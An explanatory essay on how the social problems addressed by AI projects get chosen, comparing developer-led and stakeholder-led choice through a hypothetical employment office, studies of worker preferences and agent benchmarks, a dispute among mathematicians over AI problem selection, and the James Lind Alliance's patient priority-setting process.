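# Who chooses the social problems that AI is used to solve: developers, funders and the people affected

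## How a social problem becomes an AI project

"AI for social good" is the usual name for projects that apply AI to health, poverty, the environment and similar public aims. One such project counts cattle in satellite images to check whether a conservation policy works. Another sorts environmental complaints so that government staff see the serious ones first. Before anyone builds a system like this, someone has to decide which problem should get the data, money and engineers' time, and which should wait. Choosing among problems in this way is called agenda-setting.

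Buyers help choose which problems commercial products address, but they have less influence in AI for social good. *Becoming Good at AI for Good* (Kshirsagar, Robinson and colleagues, 2021), which draws on two years of projects at a Microsoft research lab, explains that non-profits, social enterprises and governments often define the problems in this field because the private sector has not solved them. The people affected seldom pay for the system, so they cannot reject it by not buying it.

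The word "good" also does little to narrow the choice. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) review attempts to define it. The best known, by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, covers any AI system that prevents, mitigates or resolves problems harming human life or the natural world, or that enables "socially preferable" developments. Ben Green, a critic of the field, objects that "AI for social good" is vague enough to cover both police reform and predictive policing. Bondi and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of rules can determine whether a system is good, and that the community it will affect has to judge. They concede that this creates another problem, since members of one community can disagree.

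### The people involved

A social problem is a condition that harms or holds back a group of people, or damages the natural world, and that organised effort could plausibly change. A developer is a person, company or research group that builds AI systems. A stakeholder is someone who lives with a problem, works on it directly, or would be affected by an AI system built to address it.

That last definition is deliberately broad, and it covers people who want incompatible things. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) quotes a researcher on social welfare projects who listed state agencies, courts, judges, attorneys and IT contractors as stakeholders, along with children, who by law cannot make the decisions. An agency and an attorney can be on opposite sides of the same case. Readers therefore learn little from the statement that "stakeholders chose the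 problem" unless they know which stakeholders did.

Developers mostly meet stakeholders through a community organisation. This is a non-profit, public service or local group that works on a social problem and often speaks for the people affected, though it is not identical to them. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) calls the philosophy behind this arrangement "helping the helpers", and counts hospitals and government agencies among the helpers. But these organisations also have their own interests, such as getting grants, and people within them may want different things from a project. Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Come to us first*, interviewed 16 people from community organisations about 14 AI projects. One interviewee had gone into a project as an experiment and was happy with a proof of concept, while colleagues expected a finished tool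 that would automatically turn documents into spreadsheets.

The roles can overlap. *AI Adoption in NGOs* (2025), a review of 65 documents, found that large non-governmental organisations are better able to develop complex AI projects in-house, while smaller ones tend to use off-the-shelf tools. A big charity with its own data team is both a developer and a community organisation. Funders are a separate party. A foundation or ministry that pays for a project can decide which project happens, even if it builds nothing and its staff neither live with the problem nor work on it.

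### An employment office with four candidates

Consider an invented employment office with money for one AI project. Four candidates are on the table:

- a risk score that estimates how likely each new jobseeker is to become long-term unemployed;
- help with forms, for people who get stuck on applications;
- late benefit payments, where a system would find stalled claims and speed them up;
- summaries of case records, so that a caseworker can prepare for a meeting without reading the whole file.

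The office is invented, but all four candidates resemble real systems. According to the OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security*, half of the public employment services in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, already use AI. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* describes a statistical model designed to sort jobseekers into three groups by their prospects, with each group receiving different support. In Catalonia, the OECD reports, a rule-based system gathers a household's data and fills in the report used to decide whether an energy company must keep supplying it. Before the system was introduced, by one estimate, more than half of eligible households missed out because of the procedure and paperwork. Germany's federal employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit (2026), uses document recognition to automate part of child benefit approval. Staff at France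 Travail, the French employment service, use language models to summarise jobseekers' histories, according to *France Travail empowers job seekers with AI* (2026), a page by Mistral AI, which supplies the models.

A developer would quite likely start with the risk score, because the office already holds the records and the outcome to predict is already defined. Germany, for instance, counts unemployment as long-term from 12 months. The records can be extensive. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) includes a German case study of 553,980 spells of unemployment among 274,515 jobseekers, in which a model predicts the length of a spell in days. A developer can check such a prediction against what happened, but that doesn't show whether a better score does more for jobseekers than helping more of them. The prediction-access ratio is one way to measure this. It divides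 the gain from reaching more people by the gain from predicting better who needs help, for stated increases in each. A company that sells language models might well start with the summaries instead.

*Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes a study of caseworkers in Denmark, where the national labour agency had already built a score for the risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers struggled to understand the score and were unclear about its purpose. At a workshop with 35 to 40 of them, they were more interested in help with understanding medical documentation, and in advice they could take to a manager to justify the cost of requesting it. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the information on a case was scattered across more than 20 IT systems and organisations. Caseworkers in that position might reasonably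 put summaries of case information first. The evidence is thin, however, because only nine or ten people at the workshop had worked in job centres, and nobody asked them to choose between projects.

*Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* (Scott, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a workshop in Berlin with 13 unemployed migrants, most of them refugees. The participants valued face-to-face conversation with a counsellor and wanted real guidance towards work that fitted their education. They found websites and forms frustrating, mainly because of the language. Most did not object to profiling, provided that the office used it to guide people and not to refuse them help. If asked which problem AI should address, these jobseekers might well choose help with forms. Someone whose rent is due would presumably choose late payments, and a native speaker with a simple claim might choose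 neither.

If the office uses the risk score to ration counselling, it also sets jobseekers' interests against one another, because time given to one group is unavailable to others. *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries* (OECD, 2025) reports a survey across 27 countries in which only 40 per cent of respondents thought that government use of AI to process and approve applications was good for the users of benefits and services.

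### From candidate to working system

Between a problem and a working system lie six decisions, and different people can hold each of them.

| Step | Question | Who can hold the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Which problems go on the list? | Anyone: developers, stakeholders, community organisations, funders |
| Suitability test | Would AI help more than other uses of the same money and effort? | Usually developers, who know the methods; stakeholders often know the alternatives better |
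| Ranking | Which suitable candidate comes first? | Whoever convenes the process, or whoever gets a vote |
| Funding | Which candidate gets money, and for how long? | Funders, or an organisation with its own budget |
| Problem formulation | What are the inputs, the target and the measure of success? | Mostly developers, with the organisation that supplies the data |
| Building or dropping | Does the system go into use? | Developers, the organisation that would run it, and funders, who can stop paying |

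Real projects do not follow this order. A funding call, the public document that invites proposals and states what a funder will pay for, can set the list before anyone at the office meets to write one. A developer may start with a formulated task and then look for a problem to apply it to. In one project that Lin and colleagues studied, an academic team found an organisation's datasets online and then proposed a partnership to use them to answer a question about immigration.

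According to the interviews, a member of the community organisation started seven of the 14 projects, and a technology team made the first approach in five. For the other two, the interviewees had joined after their organisations signed up. These figures may not be representative of the whole field, because Lin and colleagues looked for projects with a public presence in English and heard back from only 14 of the 50 organisations they wrote to.

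Even a community organisation that starts a project may not get to choose its problem. One interviewee's organisation applied for a grant from a technology company and submitted several ideas. The company picked one that was not the organisation's favourite. The grant provided three months of work on it by a student research team, but the organisation never used the resulting model.

Developers have influence at the suitability test and again at formulation. Partners bring their problems to the Microsoft lab, but its data scientists say what is feasible. One partner wanted a model that could detect an author's intentions from texts of a sentence or two. The lab persuaded the partner to have the texts sorted by topic instead, which was achievable with the labels the two could produce together. Kshirsagar and colleagues present this as a success, and it may have been, since the partner gained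 a new source of data. But the model no longer did quite what the partner had asked for. Kshirsagar and colleagues also write that in other cases a developer may have to tell the partner that AI cannot meet the goal at all.

Ranking is the step with the least agreement on method. *Towards Automated Scoping of AI for Social Good Projects* (2025), which reports an attempt to have a language model write project proposals with no human involved, names subjectivity as a recurrent difficulty, because how important a problem seems depends largely on the knowledge and background of whoever is judging it. The dispute at the employment office is entirely about this judgement. The four candidate projects help different people with different things, and the office has no shared unit for comparing hours of a caseworker's reading time with a late payment.

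Many projects stop before deployment. Lin and colleagues studied 14 projects, and only two were deployed, although many of the interviewees had expected a working product.

When some problems draw far more projects than others, the cause could lie at several of these steps. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) examined 112 papers on using agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) for social good and sorted them by the United Nations' development goals. Peace, justice and strong institutions came up in 39 papers, health in 22 and reduced inequality in 16, with some papers counted towards several goals. The paper gives four possible explanations for why other goals are neglected: they may be unsuitable for AI, lack data and partners, attract less funding, or concern communities whose problems researchers do not see. A count of papers cannot show whether a goal was left alone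 because it is unsuitable for AI, which would be a sound reason, or because researchers did not see the problem and so nobody proposed it.

### Who leads the choice

In developer-led choice, the people who build the AI decide which problem to work on. In stakeholder-led choice, the people affected by a problem, or working on it, propose the candidates and have the final say. Consultation and shared leadership fall between the two. If a software firm offers the office a risk score and the office accepts, the choice is developer-led. If the firm first surveys jobseekers about the four candidate problems and then decides for itself, that is consultation. In shared leadership, caseworkers, jobseekers and developers sit on a panel and must all agree. When the choice is fully stakeholder-led, jobseekers and caseworkers write the list and choose from it, and the developers advise on what is feasible.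 A funder who picks alone falls outside this range, because neither developers nor stakeholders have led.

Researchers have often described a range of ways to involve people in a project, many of them citing Sherry Arnstein's ladder, which ranks forms of public involvement by how much power citizens get. Delgado and colleagues distinguish four levels. Designers can consult stakeholders by collecting their preferences, include them in deliberation over options that someone else has defined, collaborate with them on new options, or let them own the process, rules and outcome together. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) applies a similar scale to agenda-setting. Under "consult", people comment on areas of focus that the project team has already picked; under "partner", the two sides pick the areas together; under "empower", stakeholders have a high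 level of control over the agenda. Delgado and colleagues add that their scale is meant to describe projects, not grade them, so stakeholder ownership need not always be the right aim.

Most work described as participatory involves people in designing a system whose purpose someone has already fixed. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on participatory AI projects. Stakeholders had a say in the user interface in all 80, but the project team brought them in to shape the system's scope and purpose in only eight, and in none could they rule out AI. Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that this last result partly reflects their sample, which consisted of projects that were about AI from the outset. If a group of jobseekers had talked an office out of using AI, there would have been no AI system to write a paper about. The sample does not so easily explain why only eight projects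 involved stakeholders in shaping scope and purpose.

Jobseekers at the employment office might spend an afternoon improving the wording that explains a risk score. They would have helped to design the score, but their payments would still arrive late. Scott and colleagues ran into this problem at a workshop in Berlin on how algorithmic tools for employment services should look. They found that designing technology within the existing service would not address the problems the jobseekers described, and argued that the service's aims should change before anyone explored technical solutions.

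## How developers choose problems, and what their choices leave out

Developers usually work in the opposite order from the one Scott and colleagues recommended. They start with something they can already do, such as predicting a number from past records, and look for data to do it with. Among the problems that come with data, they prefer those with a clear objective and a result that someone can check. Then they find a partner. The academic team that came across an organisation's datasets online before proposing a partnership followed this order almost exactly.

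There are good reasons for every step. Projects without data usually fail, and developers cannot improve a system if they cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. But every step also excludes some problems without anyone asking how much those problems matter to the people who have them.

### What developers look for

Some developers have written their criteria down. Demis Hassabis co-founded the AI company DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) gave three conditions for a problem that suits AI:

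- a massive combinatorial search space, meaning that the possible answers are combinations of many parts, far too many to try one by one;
- a clear objective function, which is a number that measures how good any candidate answer is;
- a lot of data, or an accurate and efficient simulator that can generate it, or both.

The board game Go meets all three conditions. It has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The rules clearly determine who has won, and a program can play against itself as often as its owners can afford. The University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI* quotes Hassabis comparing the work to finding a needle in a haystack. A program cannot check every possibility, so a neural network has to learn where to look.

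Hassabis was talking about science, and it would be unfair to judge the conditions by how well they sort the problems of an employment office. They do show what a test of this kind can and cannot do, though. A problem can meet all three and be of little consequence, as a board game is. Late benefit payments would fail the first condition however many people fell behind on their rent, because finding a stalled claim doesn't require a search through astronomically many possibilities. The conditions are about what the method needs. (More formal suitability tests also compare AI with other uses of the money.)

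Microsoft's AI for Good lab works much closer to social problems. Kshirsagar and colleagues write that most of its projects start when a partner shares a dataset it has already collected and labelled, or points to a public one. Commercial teams often have a budget for gathering data for a particular task, but the lab's partners mostly don't. What an organisation happened to record, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose, therefore largely determines which of its problems can become a project. An employment office, for example, has a file on everyone who registered but may have nothing on people who gave up halfway through the form.

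Even within a single project, developers can have the least data on the part of the problem that matters most. Kshirsagar and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies fish from underwater cameras. It may be very accurate on a few common species, but the researchers need it to spot a rare one, because a sighting could decide whether a development goes ahead. When pictures of the rare species are scarce, Kshirsagar and colleagues write, the partner may have to postpone the model and spend time collecting and labelling more data.

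Public datasets can also be a poor basis for choosing a project. Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets and prediction contests, had one for predicting the outcome of pregnancies in India. It lacked key data from the original survey, and the predictions were misleading. An organisation that wanted to reduce infant deaths could have relied on those predictions to choose its project.

The lab has a list of seven questions for agreeing on what a project will do. They cover whether the partner needs a prediction or a way of seeing its data, what computers and technical staff it has, how private and how well documented the data are, and how to use the partner's own knowledge of the field. One is whether the problem needs new machine-learning techniques, partly because these add time and risk, and partly because they might give researchers something interesting to work on. None is about which of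 the partner's problems is most pressing, or what else the partner could do with the same effort.

The lab would presumably answer that this is for the partner to decide. Kshirsagar and colleagues say they leave it to the partner's experts to define positive impact. That is reasonable, and more modest than a developer deciding what is good for everyone. But an organisation that approaches an AI lab has already picked the problem that looks most suited to AI, and the lab never hears about the others.

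### Letting a language model choose

Few people understand both AI methods and the social problem, and public bodies that cannot find such a person may pay for a badly scoped project or miss a useful one. *Towards Automated Scoping of AI for Social Good Projects* reports a 2025 experiment that tried to fill this gap with language models. Its designers reasoned that a system even 60 per cent as effective as an experienced professional could help many organisations. The experiment is also useful because the designers had to write out the steps a developer takes in scoping a project as a series of instructions.

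The system takes the names of the organisations involved, finds three web pages about each and summarises the organisations' aims. It then prompts the model, in the role of an AI expert advising the organisation, with the question "What are 5 problems your organization currently faces?" The model writes search queries, reads the results and lists the problems it finds. It gives each problem two scores from 0 to 100, one for relevance to the organisation and one for tractability. The system picks one problem at random, favouring those with higher average scores. It then looks for academic papers on AI methods that might suit the problem, and writes a proposal.

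In one worked example, the organisations included a conservation charity and a policy foundation, and relevance and tractability counted equally. Using technology against the illegal wildlife trade scored 90 for relevance and 85 for tractability. Reforming probation and parole, which affect about 3.7 million adults in the United States, scored 75 for relevance and 55 for tractability, so it had a smaller chance of selection.

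The experiment compared the machine proposals with 21 projects from Data Science for Social Good, a programme that pairs students with public-sector organisations and has an experienced researcher guide the scoping. A blind review scored the human and machine proposals from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, thoroughness, feasibility and expected effectiveness. The human proposals averaged 3.86. Those from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.58 points higher with a simple prompt and no search steps. DeepSeek-V3's scored 0.62 points lower than the human average with a simple prompt, but nearly matched it with the full system. The differences for OpenAI's GPT-4o were too small to mean much. All three models are now old, and newer ones would probably write better proposals.

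A language model could already write a proposal that a reviewer liked at least as much as an expert's. This result concerns the quality of the proposals. The review covered whether a problem was related to the organisation's goals, but nobody asked the organisations whether it was the one they wanted solved. *Towards Automated Scoping* acknowledges that real scoping is a collaboration and suggests that later systems should involve people.

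Without the search steps, the models also often proposed the same problems. Each model made five proposals for each of the 21 cases, 105 in total, but Gemini's covered only 31 different problems and GPT-4o's only 34. The search steps raised these numbers to 65 and 57. An organisation that asked a chatbot for project ideas without such steps would probably get the most obvious ones.

DeepSeek-V3 generated a proposal for the New York mayor's Public Engagement Unit to analyse social media to work out how to reach residents with limited access to digital platforms. Those residents would be largely missing from the data. A human expert would probably have noticed this, but developers make the same mistake less visibly whenever they start from the data that exist.

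The model was instructed to propose a solution that used AI and to avoid anything trivial, purely analytical or based on outreach. So the system could have suggested a translation tool to help the migrants at the Berlin workshop with their forms, but not a human interpreter.

### What workers want and what start-ups build

The largest study comparing what AI can do with what people want it to do covers paid work in the United States. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) presents WORKBank, a database containing two sets of ratings for 844 computer-based tasks. The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated how much they would want an AI system to do tasks from their own jobs if it could do them completely. The scale ran from 1 ("not at all")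 to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, the workers considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their jobs. Separately, 52 AI experts used the same scale to rate how far existing systems could automate each task.

The two ratings together place every task in one of four zones.

| | AI can do it | AI cannot yet do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want it automated** | "Green light" | "R&D opportunity" |
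| **Workers do not want it automated** | "Red light" | "Low priority" |

Workers' ratings of which tasks they wanted to hand over to AI were only weakly related to experts' ratings of which tasks AI could do. The correlation was 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both groups ranked the tasks in the same order. Noise may have lowered it somewhat, because on average no more than about eight workers rated each task and the experts agreed with one another only moderately. Even allowing for that, a developer who knows that AI can do a task still knows very little about whether the people who do it want to hand it over.

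Workers were open to automating many of their tasks. Their average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1 per cent of them, and the reason they gave most often was to free up time for more valuable work. But they were less keen to give up tasks that they enjoyed or thought their jobs depended on. In the arts, design and media, only 17.1 per cent of tasks had a positive rating. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, a March 2026 survey of workers and developers, similarly found that workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, good feelings and autonomy more than they did less exposed tasks.

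Shao and colleagues looked at companies backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, to see where investment was going. They had a language model read each company's description and match the company to the tasks it might automate. Of these matches, 41.0 per cent fell into the red-light and low-priority zones, where workers did not want automation.

This figure alone does not show that start-ups prefer to build what workers don't want, though the paper's talk of "critical mismatches" encourages that reading. It has to be compared with the number of tasks in those two zones, because start-ups that ignored workers' wishes and chose tasks at random would also land there in proportion to that number. Shao and colleagues found no significant difference between the zones in the average number of start-ups per task. Workers rated 53.9 per cent of tasks at or below the midpoint. If the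 zones divide at that point, the unwanted tasks made up more than half of the total and attracted 41 per cent of the matches, which is, if anything, less than their share.

The data therefore suggest that companies are indifferent to workers' wishes more than that they prefer tasks workers don't want automated. The project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, similarly says that the investment "does not skew towards" the two zones where workers want automation. The paper is also inconsistent about what the 41 per cent measures. Its summary applies the figure to matches between companies and tasks, but a later passage applies it to companies. These are different measures, because one company can match several tasks.

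Start-ups can be indifferent to workers and still be strongly drawn to fields that developers know. The five occupations with the most matches were all in software or business analysis, among them computer programmers and software testers.

The capability ratings describe the systems of early 2025, and AI has advanced a lot since. Many tasks that the experts rated as beyond AI have presumably moved into the left-hand column of the table, some into the green-light zone and some into the red. The workers' ratings may be less out of date, though people can change their minds about a tool after using it. Stanford's list of follow-up work, which runs to May 2026, includes no new ratings of the 844 tasks. *AI Exposure Scores*, a review from June 2026, still cites this audit to argue that measures of what AI can do leave out what workers want.

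The nearest thing to an update is *JobBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on 130 tasks from 35 occupations. It is based on the work that people in WORKBank most wanted to delegate, such as checking facts against different sources for a reporter. In May 2026 the best of 36 models scored 45.9 per cent. The test is a more demanding measure than an expert's opinion, but it covers only tasks that people wanted to delegate, so it cannot show how many tasks AI has since learned to do that people did not want to delegate.

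WORKBank also leaves out the views of the people whom workers serve, because its survey covered workers' opinions of their own work. More recent ratings would not fix this. A caseworker might be glad to hand over the first interview with a new jobseeker, for example, but the jobseekers in Berlin valued that conversation.

### Choosing what is easy to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems and often train on similar tasks, so the people who write benchmarks help decide what AI becomes good at, well before anyone approaches a charity or ministry.

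In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (March 2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared these tasks with the work that people actually do. They gathered 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks in total. They sampled about 10,000 of the tasks and had a language model match each one to fields of work and skills, again using O*NET. On 90 examples that two people also checked, agreement was around 90 per cent.

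Tasks in computing and mathematics, mostly programming, dominated the benchmarks, although that field accounts for only 7.6 per cent of US employment. The physical nature of other work does not fully explain the gap. By the study's estimate, 88 per cent of management work and 70 per cent of legal work is digital, yet management accounted for only 1.4 per cent of the examples and legal work for 0.3 per cent. Personal care and service, where wages are low and much of the work is physical, also received little attention.

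The benchmarks covered skills just as unevenly, concentrating on "getting information" and "working with computers", which by the study's weighting represent 3.1 and 2.4 per cent of employment. They barely covered dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience". Benchmark makers favour work that they can describe in a short written instruction and whose results a computer can verify. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but a manager's objectives are often ambiguous, and it may take months to find out whether a decision was good.

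The explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues inferred it from the pattern without asking benchmark makers for their reasons. Researchers who program for a living might also write programming tasks because they understand that work. The study does offer some evidence against a simple economic explanation. Management accounts for a large share of US wages, so it would have ranked much higher if the value of the work had guided the choice.

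Counting tasks may overstate how well benchmarks cover a field, because benchmarks often test a substitute for the task. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12,464 O*NET task descriptions into 18 kinds of activity and lists the common substitutes for each. Advising means fitting a recommendation to a particular person or case, but benchmarks often test it by having the model reply in a chat. A model could therefore do well on "advice" without anyone having checked whether it can help a refugee with a foreign degree find suitable work. Similarly, investigation means reconstructing what happened from evidence, but benchmarks commonly test whether the model can find the right documents.

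At the employment office, all this makes developers more likely to choose the risk score, because nobody has an equally simple way to measure whether a conversation with a counsellor is good.

### The case for letting developers choose

Developers have a better defence than these figures might suggest, partly because they know what will work. Kshirsagar and colleagues report that some partners arrive believing that an existing tool will adapt to a very specialised purpose with little or no training data. Caseworkers and jobseekers choosing without advice could easily spend their whole budget on something impossible. This is a strong argument for involving developers but a weaker one for letting them decide, because being able to rule out impossible projects doesn't give them special knowledge of how to rank the rest.

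The concentration on software also has an advantage. People in every field use software, as Wang and colleagues concede, so an AI system that programs well can speed up work outside the technology industry. For example, if the employment office pays claims late because two old databases do not exchange information properly, a good programming agent could help more than a model trained on benefit claims. Wang and colleagues add that general programming benchmarks miss much of what is particular to other fields. They do not measure how much programming skill carries over to those fields, and the amount probably varies a lot between them.

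The third defence is that the developers of general-purpose models hardly choose problems at all. They release a model, and users decide what to do with it. With their employer's permission, the Danish caseworkers who wanted help with medical documents could try a model without having to persuade anyone to start a project. The researchers who built WORKBank object to relying on users' choices in this way. They compared their ratings with records of how people used Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of the use.

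That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is almost two years old and does not account for how many people work in those ten occupations, which might be few. Shao and colleagues suggest that the records reflect early adopters, who may be less unusual now.

A more lasting difficulty is that users can choose only problems that are in their own power to solve. A jobseeker can ask a chatbot to explain a form but cannot use it to release a stalled payment, because that requires access to the office's claims system and the authority to make changes in it. Even with general-purpose models, whoever controls the system still decides whether AI is used on problems like this.

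### Protein folding

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is probably the best argument for letting developers choose the problems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which strongly affects what the protein does. Determining that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. The introduction to *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes predicting it as a fifty-year-old problem, and AlphaFold as the first proof of Hassabis's ambition to use AI for science. Protein folding comes directly after the three conditions in the Nobel lecture.

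Protein structure prediction meets all of these criteria. A protein chain can fold in a vast number of ways, researchers can check how close a prediction is to a measured structure, and there were many measured structures to learn from. Developers also led the choice of this problem.

But biologists had already done much of the choosing. They had identified structure prediction as an important problem decades earlier, and they had built up a public archive of known structures. Since 1994 they had also run a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), in which teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and organisers compare the predictions with the measurements. DeepMind could therefore start with a problem the field already agreed was important, a fair test and data to train on.

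The success therefore suggests only that developers can choose very well from a list drawn up by people who need the answer, not that they choose well in general. Three conditions about search, scoring and data were enough because biologists had already established that the problem was important. Nobody has done the same for the employment office, and there is no contest for getting benefits paid on time or archive of the forms that people abandoned.

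AlphaFold is also a single case, and it is famous because it worked. It therefore doesn't show how often developers have applied the same conditions and chosen a problem that few people cared about.

### When the field objects

Mathematics at first seems similar to protein folding, because mathematicians themselves selected its famous open problems and proofs can be checked. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. The problem is whether the equations that describe fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The Clay Mathematics Institute named it one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for solving each.

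Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against how AI companies were choosing problems. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, introduces it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they object to companies using such problems as benchmarks, which they believe harms mathematics and mathematicians. Cornelißen (2026), in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, quotes them as calling solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim of understanding.

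A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. Solving famous mathematical problems worked as a proxy for finding new ideas because human mathematicians usually needed one to solve them, and others could then use it elsewhere. If a machine can produce a proof without giving anyone the idea behind it, mathematicians get the answer without most of what they wanted it for.

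Stanislav Smirnov, a signatory who teaches in Geneva, explained the loss with a comparison in *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), an interview in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊. Friends had told Smirnov that mathematicians who complained about AI were like labourers who resented the mechanical digger. Smirnov preferred to picture the digger at an archaeological site, where it would be faster than people with hand tools but might destroy what they had come to find. Smirnov still found it understandable that the companies used mathematics as a yardstick, because their models had become so strong that it was hard to find any other suitable test.

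Wang and colleagues saw the same convenience in the benchmarks for agents, and mathematicians had worried about it before the Navier–Stokes result. In June 2026 the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, called for action on the use of AI in mathematical research. A UC San Diego article on the declaration warns that researchers may come to favour questions because they suit automated methods rather than for their deeper value. If so, the companies' criteria would also influence the mathematicians' own agenda.

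Many biologists needed protein structures for further work and cared less about how a computer had found them, whereas in mathematics much of the point was to understand how the answer was reached. Cohn (2026) goes further in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, arguing that even people who care only about useful answers need that understanding, because without it they cannot work out what to ask next.

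Developers have a fair reply to some of this. Mathematicians published the list and offered prize money for solutions, which invited others to attempt the problems. Mathematicians also disagree about the declaration. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), but the same site carries a response from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that people can study a machine's proof together, as they already do with human proofs too long for any one person to absorb. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign. Yet *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*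 (Gowers, 2026) begins with a failed childhood attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which taught Gowers a lot.

Tao writes that the declaration grew out of a week's discussion among its signatories, and regrets that there was no wider process like the one behind the Leiden Declaration. Twenty-five Fields medallists can still get the attention of an AI company and the world's newspapers in a few days, but jobseekers who think that an office has chosen the wrong problem have no comparable way to object.

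## How patients and clinicians set priorities for health research

Medical researchers also choose problems on behalf of people who have little say. In Britain, the James Lind Alliance, a non-profit initiative, has been trying to change this since 2004. It supports priority-setting partnerships, in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on the most important unanswered research questions about a condition or type of care and publish them as a ranked Top 10. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (2026) reports more than 200 partnerships, so health research has far more experience than the AI field of letting stakeholders set priorities. Stakeholders propose and rank the questions, but funders still decide which research to pay for.

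### From an open survey to a Top 10

Anyone connected with a topic can ask for a partnership, but they have to find the money for it. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a British public funder, pays for the James Lind Alliance's central team but does not normally pay for the partnerships. According to the Alliance's guidebook (2021), agreeing the priorities typically takes 12 to 18 months. A coordinator works on it for at least a day or two a week, an information specialist spends 20 to 30 days on the survey answers, and the Alliance's adviser gives about ten days.

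The organisers first form a steering group of patients, carers and clinicians, often with about 12 members, and the adviser chairs it as a neutral facilitator. The group's most important early decision is the scope. *Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders* (Garden, Espehana and colleagues, 2023) describes a partnership on smell and taste disorders. Its steering group brought together patients, carers, and clinicians from rhinology (the study of the nose), neurology, psychology and general practice. The group accepted questions about diagnosis, the biology of the disorders, treatment and access to care in the UK, and excluded questions about care abroad and about normal variations in smell and taste.

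The next step is an open survey. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) gives a typical wording: "What questions about X would you like to see answered by research?" People write their own questions, so a patient can raise something that no researcher has thought of. In the smell and taste survey, 99 respondents (15 per cent) had lost one of these senses after COVID-19, which implies a total of about 660.

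The answers are seldom phrased as research questions. The information specialist removes those outside the scope, groups the rest and merges similar ones into summary questions, which the steering group reviews. At this point, someone with expert knowledge could easily change a patient's question slightly. Each partnership is therefore asked in the guidebook to keep a record that traces every question on the final list to the original answers.

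The specialist then checks whether researchers have already answered each question, usually by looking for a systematic review, which gathers and compares all the reliable studies on a subject. A question stays on the list if no up-to-date review covers it, or if a review shows that the answer is still uncertain. In the early partnerships that Crowe and colleagues studied, a review counted as up to date if it was no more than three years old. A treatment's effect counted as uncertain if the confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, included the possibility that the treatment had no effect. Newer partnerships often cover care services or diagnosis too, and may need other kinds of evidence.

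This usually leaves 40 to 70 questions, according to *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020). A second survey reduces them to 20 or 30. *Ethics and health research priority setting* explains that patients' and carers' answers carry the same weight as clinicians'. Finally, 12 to 30 patients, carers and clinicians meet for a workshop. They discuss and rank the questions in small groups, move to different groups and rank them again, and then agree on ten.

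The smell and taste workshop started with 24 questions. The one that came first asked how the disorders arise in the nerve pathways, and the second asked how to educate medical professionals better. The rest of the Top 10 covered, in order:

- stem cells;
- regrowing smell receptors;
- effects on mental health;
- implants and other technology;
- better tests;
- genetics;
- treatment after COVID-19 or another viral infection;
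- coping strategies.

A smaller exercise outside the Alliance shows how many questions these processes discard. In *Patient generated research priorities to improve diagnostic safety*, 41 patients submitted 171 questions about errors in diagnosis. Eight patients, supported by four researchers, cut the questions to 30, and a round of scoring cut those to ten. Better coordination of care was among the highest priorities.

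### Do patients and researchers want different studies?

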